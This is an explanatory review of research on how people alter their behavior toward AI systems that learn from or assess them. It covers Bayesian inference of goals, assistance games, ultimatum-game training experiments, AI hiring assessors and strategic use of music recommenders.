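# How people change their behavior toward an AI assistant that is learning about them

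## What does an assistant assume when it learns from what you do?

Many computer systems estimate what a person wants from what the person does, then act on that estimate. Such a system is called an *inferring assistant*. A music service chooses the next song based on what a listener has played, liked and skipped. An AI teammate in a building game guesses what house its partner is building from where the partner lays the first blocks. People who know that a system is learning from their actions may change what they do, and then their actions no longer mean what the system's designers assumed.

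A listener may enjoy a song but skip it so that the app will not play fifty more like it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, heard of similar behavior from people they surveyed after a music experiment. One respondent sometimes withheld a thumbs-up from a song they liked, because they might like only one type of song by that artist and did not want a feed full of similar ones. The app receives only the skip or the missing thumbs-up. If it treats a skip as dislike, it misjudges the listener's taste but still plays fewer such songs, as the listener hoped. The error does no harm until something else relies on that judgment, such as a playlist of the listener's favorites.

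### From an act to a goal

To get from an act to a goal, a system needs a starting guess and a theory of the person. Statisticians call the starting guess the *prior*: a probability for each possible goal before the person does anything. The theory of the person supplies the *likelihood*, which is how probable the act would be if the person had a given goal. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

P(goal | act) ∝ P(goal) × P(act | goal)

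The sign ∝ means "in proportion to"; a final step scales the results so that they add up to one.

The likelihood amounts to a claim about the *human policy*, the rule, possibly random, that determines what a person does given their situation and goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for the game Minecraft. *AssistanceZero*, their paper, represents the human policy as the probability of each action, given the state of the world and the goal.

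Hardly anyone supposes that people always pick the best act. The usual likelihood is "noisily rational": better acts are more probable, and worse ones still happen. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the most common version, the Boltzmann model, which borrows its form from physics:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × expected value of the choice)

The rationality parameter β sets how closely a person's choices follow the value of the options. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they get closer to always choosing the best option.

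Suppose the app starts with an 80 percent probability that a listener likes a song, and that hearing it out is worth one unit more than skipping to someone who likes it and one unit less to someone who doesn't. With β at 1, a listener who likes the song would skip it about 27 percent of the time and one who dislikes it about 73 percent, so a single skip lowers the probability from 80 percent to about 60. With β at 5, the same skip lowers it to below 3 percent, because a listener would almost never skip a song they like. With β at zero, the skip carries no information and the probability stays at 80 percent. Our cautious listener's skip moves the estimate the wrong way, and the error is largest when the app's designers trust people's choices most and so set β high.

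Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that researchers in several fields assume people's choices roughly reveal what they find rewarding. Inverse reinforcement learning uses this assumption to infer rewards from observed behavior, and it also underlies the training of chatbots on human ratings and much research on recommender systems. They think the assumption leaves out too much. For instance, people misjudge very high and very low probabilities and respond to the framing of a choice. These patterns are regular, so random noise does not describe them.

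*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that, under mild assumptions about how people really behave, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. But in the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that a person followed the Boltzmann model harmed the inference far more than the person's irrationality did. One simulated person is short-sighted and heads for a nearby reward because a better one lies out of view. An observer using the Boltzmann model concludes that the distant reward cannot be much better. I think the two results are consistent, because a short-sighted policy is a large departure from the Boltzmann one and the first result concerns small departures. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues more generally that if a model cannot explain what people do when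 their goal is known, nobody can use it to infer the goal from what they do. A model that cannot explain why a listener skips songs they like has this problem.

### The fixed-human assumption

To keep using any likelihood once the assistant is running, a designer must also assume that the human policy stays the same whatever the assistant does and whatever people believe about it. This is the *fixed-human assumption*. Technical papers call such a policy stationary, or exogenous, meaning that it comes from outside the system. In recommendation, as Cen and colleagues explain, the assumption implies that a user "likes" a video with the same probability whichever algorithm served it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point to a strict form of the assumption in classic inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the observed person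 as an expert who acts as if no robot existed.

A person can follow a fixed policy and still behave differently in different situations, like a driver who stops at red lights and goes at green ones. The assumption of a fixed policy fails only when the same person, with the same goals and in the same situation, acts differently because of the assistant. Whether it fails therefore depends on what counts as the situation. Laidlaw and colleagues let their human policy depend only on the current state of the world and the goal, though they grant that a person might in general respond to the whole history of play. If the situation also included that history and the person's beliefs about the assistant, every change in behavior could be described as following one fixed policy. But to interpret a skip, the assistant would then have to know what the listener believes about it.

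Designers assume that the person's policy is fixed largely because this leaves only the assistant's policy to work out. They can then look for the assistant's *best response*, the policy that does best against a given policy of the other player. Finding it becomes a planning problem for a single agent that is unsure of the goal and treats the person as part of its surroundings. Laidlaw and colleagues found even this problem hard in Minecraft, but the difficulty is of a familiar kind. The solution remains a best response only as long as the person's policy doesn't change.

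### A game with one shared reward

In an *assistance game*, the person chooses a policy too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this two-player game as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. It starts with a randomly chosen goal that only the human sees. The human and the assistant then both act and receive the same reward, which depends on that goal, and the assistant can use the human's actions as evidence about the goal. Because they share the reward, both do better when the assistant learns the goal, so the human has a reason to help it learn.

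Someone who brews coffee as efficiently as possible while a robot watches is a poor teacher. A better one would slow down, show the robot where the spare coffee is, and explain what to do about a pot that has sat too long on the hot plate. A person who just pursues the goal is called *literal*, and one who chooses acts that also show the goal to an observer is called *pedagogic*. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) identifies the core difficulty as the fact that every act both earns reward and sends a signal, and the act that is best for one purpose may be bad for the other.

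It also complicates Bayes' rule. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) stress in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that what a robot should believe after an act depends on the person's entire policy, including what they would have done with a different goal. For example, skipping a song is evidence of dislike only if people who like the song would have let it play.

### Why behavior changes when an assistant is present

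If people in an experiment act differently with an assistant than without one, there are at least four possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

**The assistant has changed the task.** In the Minecraft game, the assistant watches a player outline a foundation and then digs it out, which leaves the player with other work. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a program trained to imitate human players placed or broke about 200 blocks when it worked alone and about 158 alongside the assistant, even though its policy was the same in both cases. Behavior can therefore change a lot while the fixed-human assumption holds. The estimate of that policy can still be wrong, because data from people working alone may include few of the half-finished houses that an assistant leaves behind.

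**The person has learned the assistant's habits.** Someone who carries a table with a robot that always turns left will soon turn left too, without meaning to teach it anything. The person's policy has changed, so the fixed-human assumption fails even though nobody is sending signals. If the machine is also changing its behavior in response to the person, the process is *co-adaptation*. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, a review covering 77 reports, note that researchers sometimes use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably. One definition they cite has partners adapting "to the task and each other", but an experiment needs to separate adaptation to the task from adaptation to the partner.

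**The person is trying to influence what the system infers.** This is called *strategic behavior*, and the cautious listener is doing it. Cen and colleagues contrast a naive user, who does whatever benefits them most right now, with a strategic user, who considers all their interactions with the system and has a belief about how its algorithm works. They imagine a user who would enjoy a cat video but doesn't want a feed of only cat videos. Her taste stays the same, but her behavior depends on what she thinks the platform tracks. She cuts the video short if she thinks it tracks viewing time, but can watch to the end without liking it if she thinks only likes count. Strategic behavior can also be helpful. One survey respondent gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted more punk.

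**The person's preferences have changed.** A listener who hears fifty similar songs may come to like them or grow tired of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize alignment methods for treating preferences as static. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues partly address this by letting the human's preference differ from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. They prove that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist well if an adversary can choose preferences in response to earlier rounds. People who are still finding out what they like are easy to mistake for people whose tastes are changing, even though what they would enjoy may have stayed the same. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that standard inference can fail for these people too.

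### The effect of being watched

People may simply act differently because they know somebody is observing them. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect, named after a telephone factory near Chicago where output rose among a group of closely supervised workers in studies between 1924 and 1933. The common explanation is that people under observation form beliefs about what the researchers expect and act accordingly.

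The evidence for the Hawthorne effect is patchy. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found a statistically significant effect in 12 of 19 studies. The pooled odds ratio, a measure on which 1 means no effect, was 1.17, but it fell to 1.06 for the five randomized trials that could be pooled, too close to 1 to rule out chance. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) found an odds ratio of 1.41 overall, but only 1.04 in the eight studies with the stronger evidence. I think the average effect in a careful medical study is small. However, it varies greatly with the task and the setting, and nearly all of these studies come from health research, so researchers experimenting with an AI system need to check for the effect themselves.

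Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, asked people to accept or reject proposed splits of $10, and told some of them that their answers would train an AI. That group rejected more of the unfair offers. But only that group saw a picture of a webcam, included as a reminder of the training, and the picture could have affected their choices by making them feel watched.

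### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different when an experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest still.

| Explanation | What the experimenter does | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| The task has changed | Gives people working alone the same situations that the assistant would have left them | They act as they would with the assistant |
| The person has learned the assistant's habits | Swaps in an assistant with different habits | People stumble at first, then improve with practice |
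| The person is influencing inferences | Changes only what people believe the system learns from, or whether it will use what it learns | Behavior follows the belief |
| Preferences have changed | Lets people choose where no system is learning | The new choices remain |
| People feel watched | Observes everyone equally, but tells only some that a system is learning | The groups act alike |

Cen and colleagues built several of these controls into their music player. They chose the songs at random, so listeners' actions could not affect what played next during the session, and varied only what listeners believed about the algorithm and later recommendations. They also recorded actions that the instructions never mentioned, such as pausing a song, because listeners were less likely to do these to please the experimenters.

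Persistence is the hardest of these signs to interpret. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) invited participants back and told them that their answers would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept to their altered choices. A strategy for training the AI cannot easily explain this. The researchers attributed it to habit, but a lasting change in how much people mind unfair offers could produce the same result. Strategy may not have been the original motive either. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news report from the researchers' university, WashU, Kool acknowledged that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". An unfamiliar task that also involved fairness would help distinguish habit from a changed view of what is fair, since a habit of rejecting low offers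 should carry over less readily.

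## Do people act differently when they know an AI is learning from them or judging them?

People act differently in most of the experiments so far, though the change depends on what they believe about the system and whether they are aware of it. In some experiments, people believe that an AI will learn how to behave from their choices. In others, they believe that an AI will grade them, and they want a good grade. An assistant that makes inferences about its user combines the two situations, since it forms a judgment about the person and uses it to decide what to do next.

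### Teaching an AI to bargain

The $10 splits in the experiments by Treiman and colleagues come from the ultimatum game, a standard test of how much people care about fairness. If the responder accepts the proposed split, both players get their shares. Otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept anything above zero, but people often turn down offers below about 30 percent of the total.

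In the first of two experiments from 2023, 213 people recruited online each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a follow-up session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. The trainers rejected more of the offers of $1 to $3, which the researchers counted as unfair, and treated higher offers just as the control group did. The test statistics imply a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations in how often the two groups accepted unfair offers. (A standard deviation measures how much individuals differ from one another. Psychologists call a gap expressed this way Cohen's *d*, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.)

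Self-interest could explain this, because the follow-up session paid three times the bonus rate, and refusing a few offers now might lead to better ones then. In the second experiment, with 335 people, the researchers therefore added a group who trained an AI that only other participants would face. These people turned down unfair offers about as often as those training an AI for themselves, and both groups differed from the control group by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. An article from TRIADS, the university institute that funded the project, reports similar results from a further version in which nobody in the study would ever meet the AI.

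Treiman and colleagues found the effect again in a 2024 paper with five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants. According to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, they also removed the webcam picture that only the trainers had seen, and the trainers still gave up money, so the picture cannot be the whole cause. Feeling watched could still be the whole cause, because telling people that an AI is learning from their choices also tells them that their choices are under scrutiny.

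The altered choices that outlasted the training began in a first session of only about five minutes and were still present two or three days later. Whether or not a session that short can form a habit, the lasting change is a problem for anyone who collects data on people's preferences. If they suspect that training has distorted people's choices, they cannot simply measure the same people again with the training switched off.

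### Do the trainers think ahead?

The researchers did not ask participants in the 2024 experiments why they chose as they did. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) looked for the motive by having the AI learn to respond to offers, whereas before it had learned to make them. In the follow-up session, either the participant or someone else would propose a split to the AI. A selfish participant who expected to make the proposals would benefit from accepting low offers, both by earning money immediately and by training the AI to accept low offers later.

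Across three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers. The researchers conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation. The result does count against calculated self-interest, but someone who had thought hard and decided that an AI should refuse unfair offers would also have rejected them. The experiments therefore can't distinguish a considered wish to teach fairness from annoyance at a bad offer.

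The version in which nobody would meet the AI raises the same doubt. If people were paying to make the AI fairer for someone, the effect should have been weaker when nobody could benefit. Perhaps they imagined that the AI would be used outside the study, or perhaps the mention of training just made them think about fairness. Participants also had to guess how the AI would learn, because the instructions did not explain it. An AI that maximizes its own share would learn something different from a refusal than one that copies whatever people treat as fair. Treiman and colleagues expect that people would choose differently if they knew which kind they were training.

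The closest thing to a null result comes from *Opting In?* (2026), in which the same team, Treiman, Ho and Kool, let some participants choose whether to contribute to AI training. Some of them could also read how the training would use their data. Most agreed to the training, and most did not read the details. Those who agreed without reading played much like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read the details rejected more unfair offers. A second experiment found similar reading times and similar changes in behavior with long and short notices.

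The researchers take this to mean that disclosure changes behavior only in people who engage with it. But participants chose whether to read the notice, and those who read it may also mind unfair offers more. Either way, a company that trains on its users' choices would collect a mix of altered and unaltered behavior, and a record of who consented would not be enough to separate them.

### Presenting yourself to an AI assessor

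People have a more obvious reason to change their behavior when an AI is judging them than when it is learning from them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, most of them about applying for a job or a college place. People who thought an AI would assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor.

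In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college, where either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task that the researchers deliberately left unspecified. On a seven-point scale, the AI group rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 versus 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 versus 4.82), gaps of 0.44 and 0.43 standard deviations. The groups differed far more, by 1.23 standard deviations, in how strongly they believed their assessor would favor analytical qualities. In a sample of 1,166 people chosen to represent the US population, the gap in self-description was 0.30 standard deviations. It was larger among younger people but did not depend significantly on how much people knew about AI or how often they used it.

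Goergen and colleagues asked a third group to describe themselves with no assessment, because comparing only human and AI assessors cannot show which of them is distorting people's answers. Among the 1,138 people who completed both parts of this study, the average analytical score was 5.42 without an assessor, 5.60 with a human one and 5.85 with an AI. So human assessors also change how people describe themselves, but by less than half as much as AI assessors do. Participants who had a different kind of assessor at least four days later changed their answers to suit the new one.

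These shifts could affect who gets a job. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27 percent of participants would qualify under AI assessment and fail under human assessment. That figure probably overstates the effect, because some people would cross a cutoff just by answering the same questions slightly differently on another day.

People lose nothing by ticking a higher number in an imaginary application. In four further studies, participants competed for a real place in a research pool by ranking eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The positions of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if someone ranks them all at the top, 26 if they are all at the bottom, and 18 for an even mix.

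| Participants | AI assessor | Human assessor | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,789 | 16 | 18 | none |
| 2,321 | 18 | 20 | 20 (AI, after writing why their expectations of it might be wrong) |
| 2,370 | 19 | 20 | 21 (AI, after writing why it might focus on emotion and intuition) |
| 2,330 | 18 | 20 | 19 (AI first, with a human making the final decision) |

Lower medians mean that people described themselves as more analytical. A two-point difference is small, equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places. The middle two rows matter most because the assessor stayed the same and only people's beliefs about it changed. Doubting their first expectation brought people back to the level of the human-assessed group, and thinking about the AI's capacity for intuition took them past that level.

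In the study that asked participants to question their expectations, 196 people dropped out of the group assigned that writing exercise, compared with fewer than 30 in each of the other groups. This is a weakness, because those who stayed may have been unusually diligent. Even so, the two studies together are good evidence that beliefs about the assessor cause the effect.

The researchers also ran four smaller replications, with 1,424 people in all, and found gaps of 0.22 to 0.72 standard deviations. They mention other work on video interviews in which candidates faked more with some AI interfaces and less with others, so AI assessors don't all affect honesty in the same way.

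### Writing for an AI judge

All of these studies measure how people describe themselves, but Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, measured people's work. They paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs of daily life and told each person that either ChatGPT or a human would score the captions for being interesting, effortful and accurate. A caption that ranked in the top 30 percent for its photograph earned a $1 bonus. Because a fixed share of captions earned the bonus, it made no difference whether people expected one judge to be more lenient.

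Everyone wrote the same number of captions, but people with an AI judge wrote longer ones than people with a human judge, averaging 251 characters against 229. They also spent less time on each caption (85 seconds against 94) and pasted text into more of them (20.1 percent against 10.4 percent). The researchers used pasting as a sign of outside help, including help from ChatGPT itself.

It is less clear whether the work got worse. Human graders and ChatGPT both scored every caption on a nine-point scale. ChatGPT gave the AI-judged group lower scores (6.05 against 6.32), but the human graders gave that group slightly higher ones (5.07 against 4.97). The disagreement comes partly from length. Both favored longer captions, with an extra 100 characters adding about one point to a human's score and half a point to ChatGPT's. The AI-judged group's extra 22 characters therefore added about 0.22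 points to its human scores. Without that gain, its lead of 0.10 becomes a deficit of about 0.12. Across several scoring methods, Almog and colleagues find that quality at a given length was 12 to 21 percent of a standard deviation lower in the AI-judged group.

That finding holds for captions of equal length, but an employer receives the captions as people wrote them. People also wrote captions of a different length when an AI judged them, and longer captions often contain more detail. The human graders saw the captions as written and preferred the AI-judged group's overall.

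The result on pasting is less reliable than it looks because 26 people, who each pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, produced roughly three-quarters of all the pasted captions. About ten more such people in one group than in the other would be enough to explain the whole difference. The simple tests reported for length, time and pasting also appear to treat the 4,160 captions as separate observations, although they came from 208 writers, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The length-adjusted comparisons of quality account for the similarity between captions by the same writer, and those differences remain significant.

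### Fairness, prizes and effort

The wish to win a prize is the best supported of the motives these experiments suggest. When Goergen and colleagues changed what people believed about the assessor, people changed how they described themselves accordingly, as we would expect if they were acting strategically. The studies cannot show whether people were misrepresenting themselves. Someone who tells an AI "I would figure things out logically" may be bluffing, or may intend to tackle the task that way because an AI will assess it. An employer would want to know which, because a candidate who means it has told the truth about the task but perhaps not about how they will work once hired.

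People may give up money for an AI they will never meet because they want to instill a norm, or because talk of training has stirred up their dislike of unfair offers. The ultimatum game is badly suited to separating these explanations because the fair act and the instinctive act are usually the same. Driving would be a better test. Treiman told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, in an article republished by Government Technology, that people training a self-driving car might drive especially carefully, although drivers in St. Louis often run short yellow lights. If they did, they would be acting against their own habits, which would make it much easier to believe they were trying to teach the car. They might also make the car less safe among drivers who expect others to run the light.

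The idea that people were saving effort has the weakest support. People with an AI judge did spend less time on each caption, but the difference disappeared when the researchers analyzed pasted and typed captions separately. The pasting may have had more to do with embarrassment than with laziness, if people expected a human judge to disapprove of borrowed text. Participants with a human judge also said that a high score would make them happier, regardless of pay (4.41 versus 4.09 on a five-point scale), so they may have cared more about impressing their judge. Almog and colleagues did not test what people thought ChatGPT would reward, so the longer captions could be an attempt to please it.

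These motives would mislead the assistant in different ways. A person who is trying to win a prize or teach a norm shifts their behavior in a particular direction, and an assistant that doesn't account for this will err in the same direction. A person who has stopped trying gives weaker evidence, which the Boltzmann model can represent with a lower β. Text that someone pasted from ChatGPT may contain very little information about them.

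People may also respond to an AI they cannot influence. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) presents experiments based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. Participants could take a closed box alone or take a guaranteed reward as well. The contents of the box depended on an earlier prediction of their choice, so giving up the guaranteed reward could not change what was in it. When an AI supposedly made the prediction, 45 percent gave up the reward, or 42 percent if they had exchanged messages with the AI first. Far fewer did so when a random wheel determined the contents. In other scenarios, predictions by human experts moved choices in the same direction as predictions by an AI, which suggests that people were responding to being predicted and not only to AI.

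### From paid tasks to daily use

Nearly all of these participants were paid workers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. They knew they were in a study, and the experimenters made sure they noticed the AI. Trainers in the ultimatum game saw the words "Offer used to train AI" with every offer, and caption writers had a permanent reminder of who would judge them. Few everyday products give such prominent reminders. The results on consent notices suggest that many people who have technically been informed will carry on as before, so knowing that an AI is being trained could change ordinary users' behavior much less, on average, than it did in these experiments.

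The stakes were also tiny. Participants in the 2023 bargaining experiments received 5 percent of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so refusing a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents. Treiman and colleagues point out that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, and do not know whether anyone would give up a substantial sum to train an AI. In hiring, higher stakes should make people change their behavior more, because a real applicant has more reason than a survey participant to say what the assessor wants to hear.

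The evidence from real applicants is suggestive but limited. Goergen and colleagues advertised two identical event-planning jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, one with an AI assessor and one with a human. Among 278 applicants, those applying to the AI-assessed job rated themselves 0.25 standard deviations more analytical. But the researchers could not guarantee random assignment, and the application form told people to convince the AI or the recruiter, then asked directly whether they were analytical or intuitive. The researchers also surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment company's game-based test. The company had not said who would assess them, but the more strongly applicants suspected an algorithm, the more they reported adjusting their behavior. The correlation was only 0.12, and anxious applicants may be more likely both to suspect an algorithm and to adjust their behavior.

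Almog and colleagues cite earlier research on professional tennis, where the number and kinds of mistakes umpires made changed once an AI system began checking their calls. The umpires were experienced and doing their real jobs, but nobody had reviewed their calls before, so a human reviewer might have had the same effect.

People outside the laboratory also sometimes try to train a system, and not always to be fair. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to produce racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Treiman got the idea for the bargaining experiments from a milder example, the habit of swiping quickly past videos so that the app would show fewer like them.

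Time may matter more than any of this. The bargaining sessions took minutes and the captions a little over an hour, and no participant watched an AI change in response to their behavior. Someone who uses a system every day can see what it does with their choices and correct their beliefs about it, as people do when they steer a music app or decide what to tell a chatbot. Beliefs also change as the technology does. The belief that an AI values logic over feeling explains much of what Goergen and colleagues found, and a few minutes of writing overturned that belief. People who are used to chatbots that talk fluently about emotions may present themselves quite differently to an AI assessor.

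## Do people steer their recommendations on purpose?

People in the bargaining experiments might never encounter the AI they were training, but a listener who gives a song a thumbs-up may hear the effects in their recommendations for weeks. This gives listeners a practical reason to think about what the app will learn. Surveys and one careful experiment suggest that many people think about this and change what they press, skip and play. It is harder to establish how often they do so on real platforms, because apps record skips but not the reasons for them.

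### Enjoying this song or shaping the next one

Cen and colleagues turn the contrast between naive and strategic users into a small model. At step t, the platform recommends an item Z_t, such as a song. The user responds with a behavior B_t, such as listening for 50 seconds and pressing "like", and gets an amount of enjoyment U(Z_t, B_t). A naive user picks the behavior that is most enjoyable right now:

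B_t = the B that maximizes U(Z_t, B)

A strategic user expects T recommendations in all and has a belief, A, about how the algorithm turns past behavior into new recommendations. They choose a policy for the whole period that maximizes the expected total:

E[U(Z_1, B_1) + U(Z_2, B_2) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)]

Each behavior affects this sum through the enjoyment it brings now and, if the user's belief about the algorithm is right, through the songs that come later. The user acts on this belief even if it is wrong. If T is 1, there are no later songs to influence, so the two users behave the same way.

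Suppose a listener would get one unit of enjoyment from a guilty-pleasure song and none from skipping it. They believe that if they play it, the app will recommend only similar songs, worth 0.2 units each, and that if they skip it, the app will recommend a mix worth 0.5 units each. With three songs still to come, playing it gives a total of 1.6 units and skipping it gives 1.5, so they play it. With ten to come, the totals are 3 and 5, so they skip it. If they then read that the app learns only from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, they can play the song without rating it and still get the mix, for a total of 6. A naive listener plays the song in all three cases.

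Cen and colleagues derive two tests from this. The naive user's formula contains neither A nor T. So if people with the same tastes hear the same songs but behave differently depending on what they believe about the algorithm, or on whether they expect recommendations later, they cannot all be naive.

Tests that rely on button presses are harder to interpret. In the model, pressing "like" may not change how much a user enjoys a song. A naive user is then indifferent to the button, and even the wording of an instruction could decide whether they press it. A change in how long people listen is stronger evidence of steering, because cutting short a song you like means giving up some enjoyment.

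### A music player with random songs

Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people through the online service CloudResearch Connect. They excluded 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behavior was far from the average, which left 657. Each person used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions. The player drew songs at random from a bank of 196 chart songs in 16 genres, so only the instructions differed between groups.

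At the start, half the participants were told that an algorithm would study their preferences and that they would later give feedback on the songs it recommended. The other half were told that the study was about what music people in general like. The first session was a warm-up, and everyone was told to behave as they would on a service like Spotify. Before the second session, a third of participants got the same instructions again, a third were told that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and a third were told that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. Combining the two introductions with the three later instructions gave six groups (a 3-by-2 design).

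| Behavior in the second session | Heard that likes count more | Heard that listening time counts more | Expected recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs liked or disliked | 2.9 more | 3.0 fewer | 3.6 more |
| Skips within five seconds | no clear change | no clear change | 3.0 more |
| Clicks on other controls | no clear change | no clear change | 6.9 more |
| Average time per song | no clear change | no clear change | shorter |
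| Variation in time per song | perhaps less | perhaps more | less |

The two middle columns compare people with those who heard nothing new about the algorithm, and the last column compares people who expected recommendations with those who did not.

People who heard that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, 1.8 times as many as people who heard that listening time mattered (6.4). The paper's abstract gives 1.9, probably from one of the regression models, which implies that ratio.

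People who heard about listening time used the buttons less, even though their instructions did not mention them. They seem to have already believed that music apps learn from likes, and to have rated fewer songs once they heard that listening time mattered. In this group, 23 percent rated at most one song, compared with 15 percent of those who heard nothing new and 4 percent of those who heard that likes mattered.

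The evidence on listening time is weaker. Someone who thinks the algorithm tracks it should stay longer with songs they want more of and leave the others sooner, which would make their listening times more varied. The times became more varied in the group that heard about listening time and less varied in the group that heard about likes, but both differences had a p-value of .06 after correction for multiple comparisons, just above the usual .05 threshold. Information about the algorithm therefore clearly changed how people used likes, which take almost no effort, but may or may not have changed how long they listened, which is harder to adjust without losing some enjoyment.

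People who expected recommendations spent roughly a fifth to a quarter less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think they gave up some enjoyment of the music to sift through songs quickly and give the algorithm more feedback. They also gave more likes and dislikes, but every session lasted five minutes, so people who skipped sooner heard more songs and had more to rate. They did not reliably rate a larger share of the songs they heard, whereas information about the algorithm clearly changed that share in both directions. The researchers say the results per song do not alter their interpretation, but these results do narrow it, because the promise of recommendations mainly made people move through songs faster, and someone may do that simply because they are eager to find new music.

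The promise of recommendations also affected some people much more than others. About one person in seven rated at most one song, whether or not they expected recommendations. But 17 percent of those who expected them rated more than 20 songs, compared with 6 percent of those who didn't.

### Planning ahead or trying harder?

Participants sometimes do what they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. Hearing that an algorithm uses likes could sound like a request for more of them. Cen and colleagues answer that people who heard only about listening time also changed how often they pressed "like". This is a good but incomplete reply, since a cooperative participant could infer that the researchers were no longer interested in the buttons. Cen and colleagues also cite the reduced variation in listening times among people who heard about likes. They call that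 change significant when they discuss demand effects, but it is not statistically significant in their own corrected results.

Participants who expected recommendations made more use of controls that nobody had mentioned. A specific hint cannot explain this, because each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, and it revealed nothing about what the algorithm tracked. General enthusiasm could, since testing an algorithm that will find music for you is more exciting than helping with a study of popular taste, and an excited person may click more on everything.

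Cen and colleagues also point to differences by age. The promise led people under 35 to make 5.6 more fast skips, compared with 1.3 more for older people. Its effect on likes and dislikes was larger among older people (4.4 more, compared with 2.7), though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers doubt that a demand effect would vary like this, but people of different ages may try to be helpful in different ways. They had also planned to divide people at 25 but moved the line to 35 because they had too few younger participants.

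People who expected no recommendations responded to information about the algorithm about as strongly as people who expected some. This is the most awkward result for the strategic account, because if people use such information to get better recommendations, it should have mattered most to those who expected them. The study was not large enough to rule out a moderate difference. Cen and colleagues suggest that participants may have brought habits from Spotify into the experiment, which would make even the group without recommendations behave strategically. People in that group may also have wanted a study of general taste to record their own tastes correctly. A simpler explanation is that people used the information to decide where to direct their effort, and the promise of recommendations made them try harder. Extra motivation therefore probably contributed to the 3.6 additional ratings.

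Some evidence suggests that planning also plays a part. The promise added 4.7 ratings among people who used music services more than once a week, compared with 1.5 among less frequent users, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Frequent users have more to gain from good recommendations, but they probably also care more about music, so enthusiasm could also explain the difference.

Whatever the motive, the fixed-human assumption fails here. How likely someone was to rate a song depended on what they believed about the algorithm, even though the researchers had assigned those beliefs at random and the songs came from the same pool. Cen and colleagues counted likes and dislikes together and did not separately measure what people enjoyed, so the experiment does not show that people gave false ratings. Much of the change may have been honest feedback given more or less often. In that case,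 an assistant that ignored the change would mainly misinterpret unrated songs, which are weak evidence of taste when the listener thinks ratings don't count.

### What people say they do

After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their own algorithms or "hide" things from them. Some open a private browser window to look at something without affecting their recommendations or ads. One person keeps many YouTube accounts so that links from friends don't affect the main one, and another worries when a friend with different taste in music wants to search on their phone. People also send signals they don't mean literally. They leave a playlist running for a day or two to get more of a genre, or give a thumbs-up to a mediocre song by an artist they love. One respondent clicks "like" on videos they dislike and "dislike" on videos they enjoy, and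 sometimes leaves the room with something playing. They find what they want to watch through their subscriptions, and hope the algorithm never quite learns their preferences.

About 47 percent of the answers described definite strategic behavior, 28 percent described none, and the rest were unclear. Those figures are rough. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten sessions, and the share it classified as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions. The question also gave examples of strategic behavior, which may have encouraged people to remember doing something similar.

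*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) reports similar figures from a May 2025 survey of 100 people in the United States. Of these, 92 thought their interactions affected their future recommendations, 68 had interacted with something on purpose to see more of it, and 62 had avoided interacting with something to see less of it. The survey was small, and a person who had done either of these things once would count the same as one who does it daily.

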